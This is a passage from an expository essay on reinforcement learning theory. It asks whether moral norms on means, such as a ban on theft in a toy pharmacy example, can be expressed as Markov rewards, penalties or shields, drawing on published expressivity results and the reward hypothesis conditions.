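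Two agents with identical records may behave differently once the designer removes the penalty or the shield, because they have learned different things. An agent trained with a penalty for theft will keep queueing after the designer deletes the penalty, at least until it trains again. An agent behind a post-posed shield may have proposed theft on every trip, in which case it will steal on the first trip after the designer switches the shield off.

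### Norms that no reward matches

These cases show conversions failing when the situation changes. Some norms have no equivalent reward even in a single, fixed situation.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked when a designer can use a Markov reward, which depends on the current step and not on the past, to make a chosen set of policies optimal and all others worse. They give a simple example where no Markov reward can do this. It has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state.

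A rationing rule has this form. Suppose the agent passes two pharmacies and should buy one box, at either shop. Let b be the reward for buying at a shop and n the reward for not buying there. Whatever the four numbers are,

$$(b_1+n_2)+(n_1+b_2)=(b_1+b_2)+(n_1+n_2)$$

The left side is the total value of the two acceptable plans, and the right side is the total value of the two unacceptable ones, buying twice and buying nothing. The totals are equal, so the acceptable plans can't both be worth more than the unacceptable ones.

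Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward for a known, finite environment whenever one exists. They also prove that several environments can each have a matching reward even when no single reward works in all of them.

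Memory solves the rationing problem, because if the state includes whether the agent already has a box, the designer can reward the first purchase and penalise the second. Using several rewards also helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that for any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies, there is a set of separate rewards that picks it out.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, apply a stricter standard by requiring a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training seldom reaches the best one. They prove that a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. This excludes almost every problem with a constraint, except trivial cases such as a limit that every policy already meets.

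In the pharmacy example with V = 10, a penalty per theft cannot reproduce the ranking given by a ceiling on the rate of theft. Three policies steal on 0, 10 and 20 per cent of trips and are worth 4, 4.5 and 5 respectively. With a ceiling of 0.1, the middle policy is the best and the last is the worst. A penalty of p per theft changes a policy's value to 4 + (5 − p)x, where x is its rate of theft. This value is linear in x, so the middle policy can never be worth more than both of the others.

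Skalse and Abate also discuss modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". For any one environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and write an ordinary reward that matches the task. But no single reward matches a modal task in every environment, unless the task is only superficially modal.

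Some norms on means are modal, such as a rule that a shopper may carry an unpaid box only while she can still pay for it or put it back before closing time. If the shop closes an hour earlier, the designer of a shield updates the shield's model and keeps the norm unchanged. If the norm were written into the reward instead, the designer would have to find all the risky states again.

More expressive formalisms don't remove the need to choose. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an agent's objective. Regularised objectives, rewards with a finite memory and linear temporal logic can each express tasks that the other two can't. They found no formalism that was both more expressive than all the rest and easy to optimise with current methods.

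### When a reward is enough

These results don't refute the idea that rewards can express any goal, because a defender of the idea can deny that the awkward examples are coherent goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) states what the defender must then accept. It treats a goal as a preference between possible histories, including lotteries over them, and proves that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can express the goal if and only if the preference meets five conditions.

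1. Completeness: the preference ranks any two lotteries, or counts them as equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories can shrink the difference between them, but can't reverse it.

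A norm on means has no obvious quarrel with transitivity, but it may break any of the others.

A ceiling on expected violations breaks independence. Bowling and colleagues prove this with a small constrained MDP, and the pharmacy gives a similar case. With a ceiling of 0.1, always queueing is better than always stealing, because always stealing exceeds the limit. But if the agent follows the chosen option on only one trip in ten and queues on the other nine, choosing stealing becomes better. It is worth 4.5 and stays within the limit, while choosing queueing is still worth 4. This looks like a fault in the ceiling, since theft becomes acceptable only because the agent queues on other trips.

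An absolute ban on choosing theft violates continuity. Suppose collecting a box that the patient has already paid for is best, queueing is second and stealing is worst. Continuity requires some lottery between collecting and stealing to be exactly as good as queueing. Under the ban no such lottery exists, because any lottery with a chance of stealing is worse than queueing, and one with no chance of stealing is just collecting the box, which is better.

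Continuity is a reasonable demand on attitudes to outcomes, but Nozick never meant his side constraints as such attitudes. The usual defence of continuity is that people accept small risks of terrible outcomes whenever they cross a road. A shopper likewise accepts a small risk that her payment will fail, but she can still refuse to let a die decide whether she steals.

Duties that arise from a violation can break temporal indifference. Handing over the price of a box is right if the agent took it without paying but pointless if the agent has already paid, so an earlier step reverses the later preference. Memory fixes this too, but it doesn't restore independence or continuity. Bowling and colleagues note that any preference that meets the first four conditions can be expressed as a reward that depends on the whole history, although computing that reward may require remembering all of it.

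*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis, and with it the completeness condition, has to exclude goals that are incomparable or share no common measure. A person might think that the price of a medicine and the wrong of stealing it have no common scale, and still know that she shouldn't steal it. To discourage the theft with a penalty, a designer has to put the two on a common scale.

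A penalty can express some designers' attitudes perfectly. If a designer thinks a theft is exactly as bad as losing 10 points, that attitude can meet all five conditions, and a penalty of 10 captures it. An agent that steals when V = 100 is then doing what the designer wanted. A library that charges for overdue books may see lateness the same way, and be content for a reader who badly needs a book for another week to keep it and pay.
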